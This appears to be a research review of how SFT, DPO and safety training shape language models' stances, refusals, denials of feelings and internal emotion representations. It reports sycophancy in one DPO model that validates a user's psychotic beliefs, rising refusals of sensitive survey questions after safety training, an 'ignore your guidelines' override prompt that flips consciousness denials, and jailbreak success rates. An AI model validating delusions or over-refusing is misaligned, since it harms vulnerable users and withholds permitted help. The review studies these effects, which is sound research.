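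SFT set the model's stance quickly, and the stance depended on the dataset. When Llama 3 3B was fine-tuned on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. The researchers attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which they say generated WildChat's answers.

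Preference tuning on two popular datasets generally moved the stances much less than SFT did. DPO on one of them lowered neutral answers by 10 to 13 points on the three topics with reported figures. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, but that seems too strong for SimPO, which raised support on climate change by 27 points.

They then tested whether the preference data was the reason. They had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, so that every pair differed clearly in stance. When the supporting answer was chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, more than SFT had moved any of the stances above. When the opposing answer was chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because opposition had been rare after SFT. That fits DPO's loss, which is built from ratios, so raising an answer's probability from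 1% to 10% counts the same as raising it from 8% to 80%. PPO hardly moved the stance with either set of labels, probably because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the answers in ordinary preference pairs often take the same stance and differ only in style or tone. Such pairs are a weak signal about values but could be a strong one about emotional language. So their main finding, that preference tuning rarely changes values, is no reason to expect that it rarely changes tone, and might even suggest the opposite.

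Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied what happens when a later training stage contradicts an earlier one. They used multiple-choice survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. By varying the share of training examples that matched each group, they could give a model a preference and then try to remove it. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt.

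A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture removed Llama 3.1 8B's preference, however strong it had been. DPO on an even mixture changed the preference little. DPO needed a clear majority of pairs favouring the other group to bring a model with an extreme preference back to neutral.

The two losses predict this difference. Take a question with two options, A and B, and let p be the share of training examples that favour A. The SFT loss is lowest when the model picks A with probability p, whatever it did before. The DPO loss is lowest when

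log-odds of A after DPO = log-odds of A before DPO + (1/β) × log[p / (1 − p)]

where the log-odds are the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. With an even mixture, p is 0.5 and the last term is zero, so the best result for DPO is no change at all. If the model starts at 99% for A and β is 0.1, it takes 61% of pairs in favour of B to bring it down to 50%. In other words, demonstrations set a level and preference pairs set a shift from the current level.

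The same formula shows how DPO can exaggerate a small imbalance. If a model starts out picking A half the time and 60% of the pairs favour A, the loss is lowest when the model picks A about 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that training exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions the data covered. But this happened with all five training orders, including SFT alone, where the simple calculation doesn't predict it. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO with few differences to reward.

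Suppose SFT leaves an assistant that apologises in 80% of its replies to complaints, and the preference data favours the apologetic answer in exactly half the pairs. Under the formula, which is a simplified account, DPO would leave the rate at 80%. A developer who saw no change might wrongly conclude that DPO can't affect apologies, when the rate stayed the same because the pairs favoured neither kind of answer.

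### What decides which method does more

Neither SFT nor DPO always changes emotional language more than the other. The effect of SFT depends mainly on how much the demonstrations differ from what the model already writes in the same situations. SFT usually starts from a base model, where that difference is greatest, and this alone favors SFT in any comparison of stages. The effect of DPO depends on how consistently the chosen answers differ in tone from the rejected ones. A few hundred pairs can be enough to change tone if frustration is the main difference between the answers, while several hundred thousand may leave it unchanged if warmth is equally common in both.

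Demonstrations work well for introducing a phrase or manner that the model rarely uses, because they show it directly, whereas DPO can make a rare answer ten times as likely and still leave it rare. Preference pairs are better for removing a habit, particularly one that appears in otherwise acceptable answers. SFT can also remove a habit, but the demonstrations must not contain milder forms of it and probably need to cover the situations where it occurs.

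This may explain the OLMo 2 result. GPT-4o rated the answers in OLMo 2's preference data partly on helpfulness, and it would probably rate an answer with only sympathy lower than one that also told the user what to do. If the data contains many such pairs, the contrast between their answers could teach the model not to replace help with comfort, without discouraging comfort itself. The SFT data lacks this contrast because it has no rejected answers. One could check this explanation by counting the pairs in which both answers are sympathetic but only the chosen one gives practical advice.

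## What safety training adds

Ai2 mixes its safety examples into the SFT and preference data, so no two adjacent OLMo or Tülu checkpoints differ only in safety training. If safety training changes emotional language, the change is most likely to appear in denials of feelings. "As an AI, I don't have feelings" resembles a refusal, and developers who worry that users will become attached to a chatbot have a reason to train it to say this. Refusals and denials are also linked inside the models. Kim, Street and colleagues found in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) that removing the internal direction that drives refusals makes finished assistants attribute more consciousness and sentience to themselves. Researchers have measured denials and related behaviour after each training stage of several OLMo models, but have not shown which training examples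 are responsible.

### Training with and without safety data

To isolate what safety training adds, a researcher can repeat the same training without the safety examples and compare the result with a normal run. Leaving examples out also makes the dataset smaller, so the researcher would need to replace them with other examples or train a third model on data with the same number of examples removed at random. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used random removal as a control when retraining several small models, including OLMo 2 1B, on data filtered to make them safer. For Qwen 3 1.7B, an automated attack succeeded in 47.7% of attempts after ordinary training, 37.0% after training on the filtered data and 52.0% after random removal. Removing examples at random also changed the success rate, raising it by 4.3 percentage points over ordinary training.

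When Lambert and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model without the safety datasets, its safety average changed but most skills stayed roughly the same. They concluded that the safety data was generally "orthogonal" to the other data. This is weak evidence about tone, because the benchmarks don't measure it. A model can pass a refusal test with "I can't help with that" or with "I'm so sorry you're going through this, but I can't help with that".

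Other safety evaluations also leave out emotional language. The nine benchmarks in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which come from Ai2's safety toolkit, cover refusals, resistance to attacks, stereotyping and hazardous knowledge. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compared an SFT mixture of only safety examples with one of only general examples, which is close to the right design, but it reported attack success and usefulness rather than emotional language. Two older sets of models, from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) and Peking University's Beaver project, are also natural places to look, but literature searches found no measurement of emotional language in either.

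Anyone who adds such a measurement should score refusals separately. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains an apology but no comfort, so a rise in refusals could look like a rise in sympathy in a word count.

### Denials at each training stage

The most detailed record of denials is in *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which tested OLMo 2 1B after every training stage. Šekrst asked ten questions about inner life, such as whether the model is conscious, in five versions each, and collected 25 answers to each version of each question. One version asks the question directly, and another first tells the model that it is a system with no inner life. Each of the first three rows of the table is based on 250 answers per checkpoint.

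| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies an inner life when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies an inner life after being told it has none | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Refers to itself as an AI, across all five versions | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.001 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

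SFT taught the model the words for denying an inner life. The probability of "feelings" in the last row rose almost two-hundredfold, and the model began to describe itself as an AI. But SFT hardly changed how often the model denied an inner life when Šekrst asked it directly. The base model already gave many negative answers, usually in the voice of an imaginary person. DPO had a larger effect on answers to direct questions, reducing the number that claimed an inner life from 63 to 31.

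The denials depend heavily on the chat format. Šekrst gave the base model plain text and the later models their usual chat markers, then retested the later models without the markers. In plain text, the SFT model denied an inner life in 52.8% of answers after being told it had none, almost the same as the base model's 53.6%. The final model claimed an inner life in 32.4% of its direct answers in plain text, compared with 8.0% in its chat format. So the denials belong to the assistant character that the chat markers call up, which is the one users meet. The jump from 53.6% to 96.0% in the table therefore combines the effects of SFT and the change of format. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem because both models were tested with chat markers.

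Denials of consciousness also disappear easily. When Šekrst told the models to ignore their guidelines and answer plainly whether they were conscious, the SFT model said yes in 3 of 25 answers and the final model in 19 of 25. Later training made the model deny consciousness more often when simply asked, but also claim it more often when told to drop its guidelines. One possible reason is that it had become better at following instructions.

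The wording probably came from the supervised fine-tuning data. "As an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a corpus similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,660 times per billion in the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. The exact sentence "I don't have feelings" is much rarer in that mixture, at about 175 per billion. Šekrst estimates that the mixture has about 0.65 billion tokens, so the sentence appears only about 114 times in more than 900,000 examples, though other wordings will add to that. These figures may be somewhat high for the 1B model, because Ai2 removed some prompts that tended to produce "As an AI language model" from the version of the data used for that model.

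These counts cover the whole mixture, so they can't show whether the denials come from the safety data. CoCoNot's "humanizing" requests are an obvious source. The WildChat portion is another, since GPT-4 wrote those answers and often described itself this way in ordinary conversation. If most of the denials are in WildChat, training without the safety data would leave them largely intact. For the preference data, Šekrst gives one figure per phrase, combining chosen and rejected answers, although DPO learns from the difference between them.

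An assistant can deny being conscious and still describe itself as warm. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 models with public weights. Half the items concern distress, loss of control and other things that assistants are usually trained to disclaim. The other half concern warmth, absorption and positive feeling, as in "even little things can make me happy". Across 67 pairs of base models and assistants, post-training raised agreement with the warm items by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 62 pairs. Agreement with the distress items rose by only 0.04 on average, but changes in individual pairs ranged from −0.39 to +0.41.

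In the OLMo models with public training stages, the large changes on the distress items came at SFT, and DPO and RLVR only refined them. That fits Šekrst's finding that SFT introduced the vocabulary of denial. The SFT effect includes a change of format, because Plisiecki and colleagues forced base models to answer with a number but let assistants reply in their chat format. They also left out 23 models that gave too few usable answers, mostly assistants that often refused, so the results probably understate how far some models go in denying distress. The questionnaire also measures agreement with its items, which is different from writing warmly or sadly in a conversation.

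Surveys of finished assistants can't show which training stage caused a behavior. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examined 4,595 conversations with 115 models. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations when asked what they would like to write, and 18.0% of conversations contained a denial when the models later reflected on writing it. For Kimi K2.5, the rate rose from 2.5% at the first question to 100% at the second.

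### Noticing a change to internal states

Another experiment asks a model about its internal states when the researchers know the right answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, added a pattern of activity that represents a word, such as "bread", to a model's internal activations. They told the model that this would happen in half the trials and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The score is

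detection = share of "yes" answers with an injection − share of "yes" answers without one

The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B often claimed to detect an injected thought whether or not there was one. The SFT model scored −11.5 percentage points, meaning it made the claim more often when nothing had been injected. The DPO model was the first to show real detection, with a score of +9.8 points and almost no false claims.

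Denial of mental states could affect the result of this test, although the test does not measure emotional language. A model that denies having thoughts will also report that it detects none. The judge's instructions treat "I do not detect an injected thought" the same as a statement that the model has no mental states. Counting those denials separately would give a rate of denial at each stage from the existing answers.

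Macar and colleagues then ran DPO on the SFT checkpoint themselves, using 5,000 of Ai2's preference pairs, and the resulting model scored +14.4. The score was −13.5 after SFT on only the chosen answers and +0.6 after DPO with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled, so the contrast between better and worse answers mattered.

Another set of runs varied the subjects that the preference pairs covered. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing an OLMo model's DPO stage with and without safety data. Leaving out the safety pairs lowered the score by 2.9 points to +11.5, a drop about as large as the combined uncertainty of the two scores. Leaving out the multilingual pairs lowered it more, to +8.3. Training on safety pairs alone gave +3.8, the lowest score for any of the eight subjects. Detection at DPO therefore doesn't depend on the safety pairs. But every run started from an SFT checkpoint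 already trained on safety demonstrations, so the comparison covers only the safety data in DPO.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to undo denial in five finished assistants, including OLMo 3.1 32B. They made sets of about 1,000 preference pairs and used DPO on each:

- In one set, the chosen answer affirms emotions or subjective experience, and the rejected one is a standard denial.
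- In another, the chosen answer claims a functional counterpart to a human state, and the rejected one stresses that an AI is unlike a human.
- A third set prefers surprise, awe or delight to a flat, competent tone.
- The remaining two sets test tentative wording and ordinary pairs from Ai2's data.

Training on the functional counterparts improved detection in all five models, and training on the direct affirmations improved it in four. False claims stayed near zero. The gains were smallest in OLMo. SFT on the same data did not reproduce the effect and often led the models to claim detection indiscriminately.

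By contrast, models that learned to sound surprised or delighted reported more injected thoughts, but their false claims also rose sharply. So emotional expression and willingness to affirm internal states can be trained separately, and denials can fall without emotional language increasing. Macar and colleagues conclude that models learn to deny internal states during refusal training and that this suppresses detection. Their experiment shows that denial interferes with detection, but it doesn't trace the denial to refusal examples.

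### A general preference for "No"

DPO may also make a model deny feelings for a reason unrelated to feelings. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the activations for a sentence at random and asked the model whether anyone had done so. OLMo 3.1 32B rarely answered "Yes", although it could easily pick out the disturbed sentence from a pair. The researchers suspected that safety tuning had discouraged the model from reporting on itself, so they repeated the test at every stage of training.

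The base model answered at chance. After SFT, the model answered "Yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO then made "Yes" answers less common, and RLVR reduced them slightly further, as we would expect if post-training taught the model to deny disturbances.

The control questions ruled out that explanation. Some had no knowable answer, such as whether a coin the researcher had flipped landed on heads. After DPO, "Yes" became even rarer on these than on the questions about disturbances, but stayed as common as before on questions where "Yes" was clearly right. So DPO raised how much evidence OLMo needed to answer "Yes", without making it worse at telling disturbed sentences from normal ones.

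The same reluctance could explain why OLMo 3.1 stopped making false claims about injected thoughts after DPO. It doesn't easily explain why the model said "yes" more often with an injection than without one, when the SFT model had done the opposite. DPO seems to have made the model both more cautious and better at detecting injections.

A model may respond to "Are you sad?" much as it does to the question about the coin. The fall in claims of inner life that Šekrst found at DPO could therefore be partly a general shift towards "No", although that result comes from a much smaller model in an earlier family. Asking each checkpoint unanswerable questions about coins and dice alongside the questions about feelings would test this. The rise in denials would be specific to feelings only to the extent that it exceeded the rise in "No" answers about coins and dice.

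Fornasiere and colleagues did not look for the preference pairs that caused the shift. Safety pairs could have contributed, since refusing is a way of saying no, but so could pairs that reward a model for not guessing.

### Safety-related values rise and then fall

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found that OLMo 3 7B Instruct became more cautious during SFT and less cautious during DPO, so safety training doesn't seem to have pushed the model steadily in one direction.

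Their test has 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. A judge model rates how strongly an answer favours each value, and a statistical model turns these ratings into a ranking of 265 values. The researchers describe some of them as safe, including age-appropriateness and "trauma responsiveness", but not others, such as luxury and sexual freedom. Safe values rose in the ranking during SFT, which the researchers attribute to safety datasets such as WildGuardMix. They then fell during DPO, although about 10% of the preference data for this model concerns safety. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least.

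Sun and colleagues could predict much of the change at DPO before any training took place:

1. For each preference pair, they took the difference between the model's internal activations on the chosen answer and on the rejected one.
2. For each value, they found a direction in the activations from example answers that favour or oppose it.
3. They measured how far the pairs pointed along each value's direction, on average.
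4. They ranked the values by this number and compared the ranking with the changes after DPO.

The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was ρ = 0.741, where 1 means an exact match and 0 means no relationship. The preference data evidently contains a good deal of information about how these values will change.

But most of that change was a fall in refusals. For some values, the answer that most strongly favours the value is a refusal, as when a model shows respect for intellectual property by declining to copy something. A model that refuses less will score lower on all such values at once. Sun and colleagues think their method is probably detecting this simpler change. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on 16,000 pairs, the values associated with refusal rose instead.

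A lower score for trauma responsiveness after DPO would therefore not show that OLMo had become less caring, because the model might have kindly answered a question it used to refuse. It might also have become too agreeable. In one example from the study, the DPO model had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. A judge that rewards validation might rate such an answer as empathetic even though it is unsafe.

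Some evidence suggests that safety and emotion can vary separately. In the SFT model's internal representations of values, the researchers found one main direction running from safe to unsafe values and an independent one running from emotion to logic. Different preference datasets moved the model to different positions along both, so a dataset could make OLMo more emotional without making it less safe, or the reverse. However, the study ranks values and doesn't count emotional language in the answers.

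Training on preference pairs designed for safety can make a model less safe. Sun and colleagues also trained the SFT model on a well-known set of harmlessness comparisons, where the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, and it became less safe. Both answers in a typical pair were less safe than what the model would have written. Similarly, training a very sympathetic model to prefer mildly sympathetic answers to cold ones might make it less sympathetic.

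### When refusals increase instead

Other questions gave the opposite result at DPO. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave models survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 questions about sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and acceptance of gay people, OLMo 3 32B became more likely to refuse at every stage after SFT.

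| | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sensitive questions refused | 9.3% | 18.6% | 35.7% |
| Accuracy of the answers given (1 = matches the national average) | 0.599 | 0.670 | 0.667 |

Model size is probably not the whole reason for the disagreement with the values study. Zahraei and colleagues tested the 7B models too, and report that the gap in refusals between sensitive and harmless questions grew from stage to stage across the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. The type of question may matter more, since the values study uses requests for help, while a survey uses opinion questions. The 35.7% comes from prompts that tell the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, and the researchers' examples of refusals include answers that begin "As an AI...". DPO might make a model more willing to carry out requests and less willing to speak as a person. That would fit the rise in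 denials that Šekrst found at DPO, but nobody has tested both kinds of question on the same checkpoints.

Refusals rose most during reinforcement learning, which has no safety category in its data. The increase could be a delayed effect of earlier safety training or a side effect of the judge's scores for general chat, so a rise in refusals at a given stage is not evidence that safety data at that stage caused it. This mistake is easy to make because several of these studies use "safety training" or "safety tuning" to mean post-training in general.

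The second row of the table shows that the answers OLMo still gave did not get worse as refusals rose. Across the models in the study, the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers when they refused were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers they gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). A model may likewise withhold emotional language in some situations and keep it in others. An average over all its answers would mix the two, so a study should report how often each checkpoint refuses or denies, and score the tone of the remaining answers separately.

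### Which changes are specific to safety training

No change in emotional language can yet be called specific to safety training. Lambert and colleagues' experiment links safety data to scores on safety benchmarks, but no equivalent experiment covers first-person affect, user-directed empathy or denial of feelings. Denial is still the best candidate. In OLMo 2 1B, the wording of denials appeared with SFT, and denials became more common at DPO. Both stages contain safety data, but they also contain GPT-4's ordinary chat answers and many other examples that could teach the same habit.

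The easiest next step is to count denials in each dataset in the SFT mixture, and separately in the chosen and rejected preference answers. If nearly all the denials were in CoCoNot, the case for a safety effect would be much stronger.

A direct test would retrain OLMo 2 1B with other examples in place of the three safety collections, then give both versions Šekrst's questions, some unanswerable control questions and a set of messages from distressed users. If denials fell while "No" stayed equally common on the control questions, the safety data would be responsible for denial specifically, rather than a general tendency to answer "No". If denials stayed the same, the next step would be to remove the ordinary chat data. Replies to the distressed users would show whether safety data changes how the assistant comforts people, which none of these studies measured. The test would be best run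 at SFT first, because a DPO comparison that starts from the released SFT checkpoint would inherit whatever the safety demonstrations had taught.

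## Whether training changes emotion representations or only their expression

If preference tuning makes a model's answers calmer, it may have changed the internal activity that used to lead to distress, or it may have changed only the words. The answers look the same in both cases, so researchers compare the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text) before and after training.

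### How researchers extract an emotion vector

An *emotion vector* is a direction in the activations that goes with one emotion concept, such as "calm" or "desperate". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so a story had to convey the emotion through things like behaviour and dialogue.
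2. The researchers recorded Claude's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that explain half of the variation there, and removed those directions from every vector.

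Researchers read a vector by computing the cosine between it and the model's activation at some point in a text. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol, the readings change as the number of milligrams rises from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, so they don't show whose emotion it is. They mostly follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues do not take them as evidence that Claude feels anything.

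Base models have such vectors too. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated these steps on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a generation older than the Gemma that Soligo and colleagues studied. The main dimension along which Gemma's vectors differ correlates at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. So Gemma already had this structure before any assistant training, and post-training could at most change it or how the model uses it.

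### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion representations in the finished assistant and its base model using one set of vectors, taken from the assistant. If they had used a separate set for each model, a difference between the measurements could have come from the vectors rather than from training. But using one set assumes that each vector represents the same emotion in both models.

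Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base model and the assistant neutral and emotionally charged questions. They measured emotion activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer begins, because activations there predict those in the answer itself. Across the emotions, the two models' activations had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. They describe the activations as largely similar. That seems fair for the neutral prompts but a little generous for the charged ones, where the base model's activations account for less than half of the variation in the assistant's.

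After post-training, the readings rose for subdued emotions, including "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and fell for high-intensity emotions, both pleasant ("playful", "exuberant") and unpleasant ("spiteful"). The changes were very similar on neutral and charged prompts (r = 0.90), though somewhat larger on the charged ones. Post-training therefore seems to have made Claude's tone more subdued in general, not just in difficult conversations.

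The answers changed in the same direction. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model gave an answer denying any personal desires or fears about its own existence. The finished assistant's answer described "something unsettling about obsolescence". On this prompt, "brooding" rose sharply, and "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell. Post-training replaced a denial of feelings with something close to first-person affect, which is the opposite of what Šekrst found at DPO in OLMo 2 1B, though this result comes from only one prompt.

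In another prompt, a user has stopped talking to most people and prefers the chatbot. The vectors for "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active in both models, but post-training lowered the reading for "elated" and raised those for "weary" and "gloomy". A model can evidently become more subdued without losing the representations associated with warmth towards the user.

In its answer about retirement, the base model in this comparison described itself as an AI made by Anthropic, so it had apparently learned the assistant character before post-training. The comparison may therefore understate how far Claude has moved from ordinary human text. The same concern applies to OLMo base models trained on instruction data during midtraining.

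### The same comparison in Gemma 2

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell applied the method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. For each size, Hollowell used the tuned model's vectors to read both versions on the same 500 neutral dialogues. The table shows correlations across the 171 emotions, where a shift is the tuned model's reading minus the base model's.

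| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base readings with tuned readings | 0.9967 | 0.9993 | 0.9987 |
| The same, after subtracting each model's average activation | 0.833 | −0.121 | 0.954 |
| Gemma's shifts with Claude's shifts | −0.24 | +0.23 | +0.03 |

Much of the near-perfect agreement in the top row comes from each model's average activation, which contributes to the reading on every dialogue regardless of content. The second row leaves out that average and keeps only what varies between dialogues. Agreement stays high at 2B and 27B but disappears at 9B. A few activation dimensions probably cause the drop at 9B, because ignoring 21 of the model's 3,584 brings the correlation back up to 0.96.

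Instruction tuning does not seem to have a fully standard effect on emotion, because the shifts were only partly similar across model sizes. Their correlation was 0.54 between the 2B and 9B models, 0.23 between 2B and 27B, and 0.17 between 9B and 27B. Size may not explain why the 27B model differs, because Google trained it from scratch but trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one.

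The shifts in Gemma also don't look much like Claude's. "Reflective" was among the three emotions that increased most in Claude, but among the ten that tuning lowered most in Gemma 27B. "Spiteful" decreased most in Claude but had the fourth-largest increase in Gemma 2B. In Gemma 27B, tuning mainly lowered guilty and wistful emotions, such as "remorseful" and "nostalgic", and raised a mixture that included "resigned", "docile" and "anxious".

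Some of this disagreement may come from the method. The Claude readings come from a single token before an answer, on a mix of neutral and charged prompts, while the Gemma readings are averaged over the text of neutral dialogues. Hollowell also tested the 27B pattern on twelve new scenarios, predicting that five named emotions would fall. All five did, but the result for the three main ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), so Hollowell counted the prediction as unconfirmed. It is too early to call brooding, or any other particular mood, a normal result of post-training.

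Hollowell also measured how the 171 vectors are arranged relative to one another. Tuning left this arrangement almost unchanged, and no measure at the main layer moved by more than a threshold set in advance. The thresholds were stricter than necessary, though, and a less strict analysis found small but consistent changes. After tuning, the vectors matched the pleasantness of emotions slightly better and their intensity slightly worse.

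The emotions that tuning moved furthest within this arrangement were also similar across sizes. "Regretful" ranked in the top five at every size and "guilty" in the top six, possibly because assistants apologise so often. Hollowell tested whether self-conscious moral emotions moved further as a group and found no detectable effect, but the test included only seven such emotions.

A stable arrangement of emotion representations is rather weak evidence that post-training doesn't change emotional processing, because much of the arrangement comes from the vocabulary. When Hollowell built vectors from Gemma's stored representations of single tokens, before any layer had processed them, the vectors already correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings of pleasantness. Post-training could greatly change when a model writes sadly while "grief" stays closer to "sorrow" than to "delight".

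### Endpoints and stages

The Claude and Gemma comparisons cover only base models and finished assistants, so they can't show which training stage produced Claude's subdued tone. Sofroniew and colleagues examined transcripts of reinforcement learning tasks and found emotion vectors active in some of them. For example, the "panicked" vector activated when a user account that Claude was supposed to edit didn't exist, and the "hysterical" vector activated when Claude repeatedly counted the words in an image. These findings show what activated the vectors during training, but not whether training changed them.

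Hollowell describes a comparison by Reichman, Avsian and Heck, who extracted emotion directions from base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that tuning largely preserved the order of the emotions along the main directions. This again compares only the start and end of tuning. Extending the comparison to every public OLMo checkpoint would take fairly little compute, since all of Hollowell's work on six models took about 20 hours on data-centre chips.

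### Emotion concepts at six OLMo 3 checkpoints

*Too Categorical to be Human* does follow the training stages, but it uses the model's ratings instead of its activations. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They ask the model to imagine that each event happened to it and made it feel a given emotion. The model then rates the situation from 1 to 11 on 17 *appraisals*, which are judgments such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. These ratings make each scenario a point with 17 coordinates, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points.

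The study uses two distances:

- The *between-emotion distance* is the average distance between the clouds of two different emotions. A large value means that the model appraises guilt and pride, say, very differently.
- The *within-emotion distance* is the distance between two random halves of the same emotion's cloud, averaged over 30 random splits. A small value means that the model appraises every guilty situation in much the same way.

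The study uses the Wasserstein-2 distance for both. For two clouds with the same number of points, one pairs the points so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible, then takes the square root of that average. As an invented example, suppose a model rates scenarios only on pleasantness, giving two guilt scenarios 2 and 4 and two pride scenarios 8 and 10. The best pairing is 2 with 8 and 4 with 10, so the between-emotion distance is 6. Splitting either emotion into its two scenarios gives a within-emotion distance of 2. If the pride ratings rise to 9 and 11, the between-emotion distance grows to 7 and the within-emotion distance stays at 2.

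At the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B separated emotions less than the 72 people who rated the same scenarios. Midtraining brought the largest change, making the emotions much more distinct, and post-training left the distances between them nearly unchanged. The within-emotion distance was below the human level at every checkpoint. The researchers conclude that sharp divisions between emotions form before post-training begins.

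The jump could also come from OLMo learning how to do the test during midtraining, rather than learning to tell guilt from pride. A model that hasn't learned to use a rating scale may give nearly the same number to everything, which would make both distances small, as they were after pretraining. One could check this by having each checkpoint rate something unemotional, such as the weights of animals, on the same scale. If those ratings also spread out at midtraining, the jump would be weak evidence of a change specific to emotion.

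The prompts also name the emotion, so a model could rate the word "guilt" and largely ignore the situation. When the researchers removed the emotion's name for the eight finished models in their main experiment, the emotions became less distinct but were still more distinct than they were for people. The name alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result in those models.

Post-training did change how certain OLMo was about each rating. The researchers measured this with the *entropy* of the model's probabilities for the possible ratings. Normalised entropy is 1 if all eleven ratings are equally likely and 0 if one rating has all the probability. A model that gives a third of the probability each to 8, 9 and 10 has an entropy of about 0.46. If it then puts all the probability on 9, the entropy drops to 0 but the average rating stays the same. Post-training had roughly this effect, making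 the answers more decisive without moving the clouds much.

The study measures concepts, not language, so an assistant could appraise grief exactly as its base model does and still write about it in a completely different tone. The result suggests that a large change in tone at SFT or DPO need not involve a new understanding of the emotions. It may also explain assistants' standard phrases of sympathy, since training that makes a model more decisive would make it choose its most likely phrase more often.

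### Inside the retrained Gemma

Soligo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training removes distress or only its expression. DPO had made Gemma 3 27B calm, and they wanted to know whether it had also reduced the internal activity behind the model's outbursts. They repeated the DPO training with adapters (small trainable add-ons) on only some of the model's layers. If the training only filtered out emotional words just before output, adapters on the final layers should be enough to make the model calm.

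| Layers with adapters | Effect on expressed frustration |
|---|---|
| 25–30 only, or 30–35 only | Nearly as large as with adapters on every layer; average score below 1.1 on every test |
| 20–25 only, or 35–40 only | Slightly smaller |
| 40–50 only | Small |
| The last 20 | Too small to fix the problem |
| The last 30 | Close to the effect with adapters on every layer |

Adapters from layer 40 onwards were therefore not enough, but adapters on a handful of layers near the middle of the model were almost enough. The training seems to work by changing something that happens well before Gemma chooses its words.

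Soligo and colleagues also measured emotion inside the model. Gemma converts its last layer's activations into *logits*, which are scores for every token it might write next. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer shows which tokens score highest there. The researchers chose about 1,200 tokens that describe anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness. For each emotion, they averaged the scores of its tokens and calculated how many standard deviations this average was from its usual level in ordinary chats. They also corrected for the tendency of all the scores to rise and fall together during a conversation.

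In the original Gemma, the scores for every emotion except joy were raised in frustrated conversations, even before the first emotional word appeared. They peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations, mostly in the middle layers, compared with a peak of about 0.5 in the retrained model. The retrained model would not normally write such conversations, so the researchers had it process the original model's frustrated answers. Its lower scores therefore can't simply come from calmer text.

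### Has the distress gone, or is it hidden?

These results rule out the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model computes the same distress as before and the last few layers replace the words. They are weaker evidence against other kinds, because a model that had learned to conceal distress would also have to select its words before writing them, and might do so in the middle layers. Adapters on layers 30–35 could stop an internal state from affecting the words without changing earlier layers.

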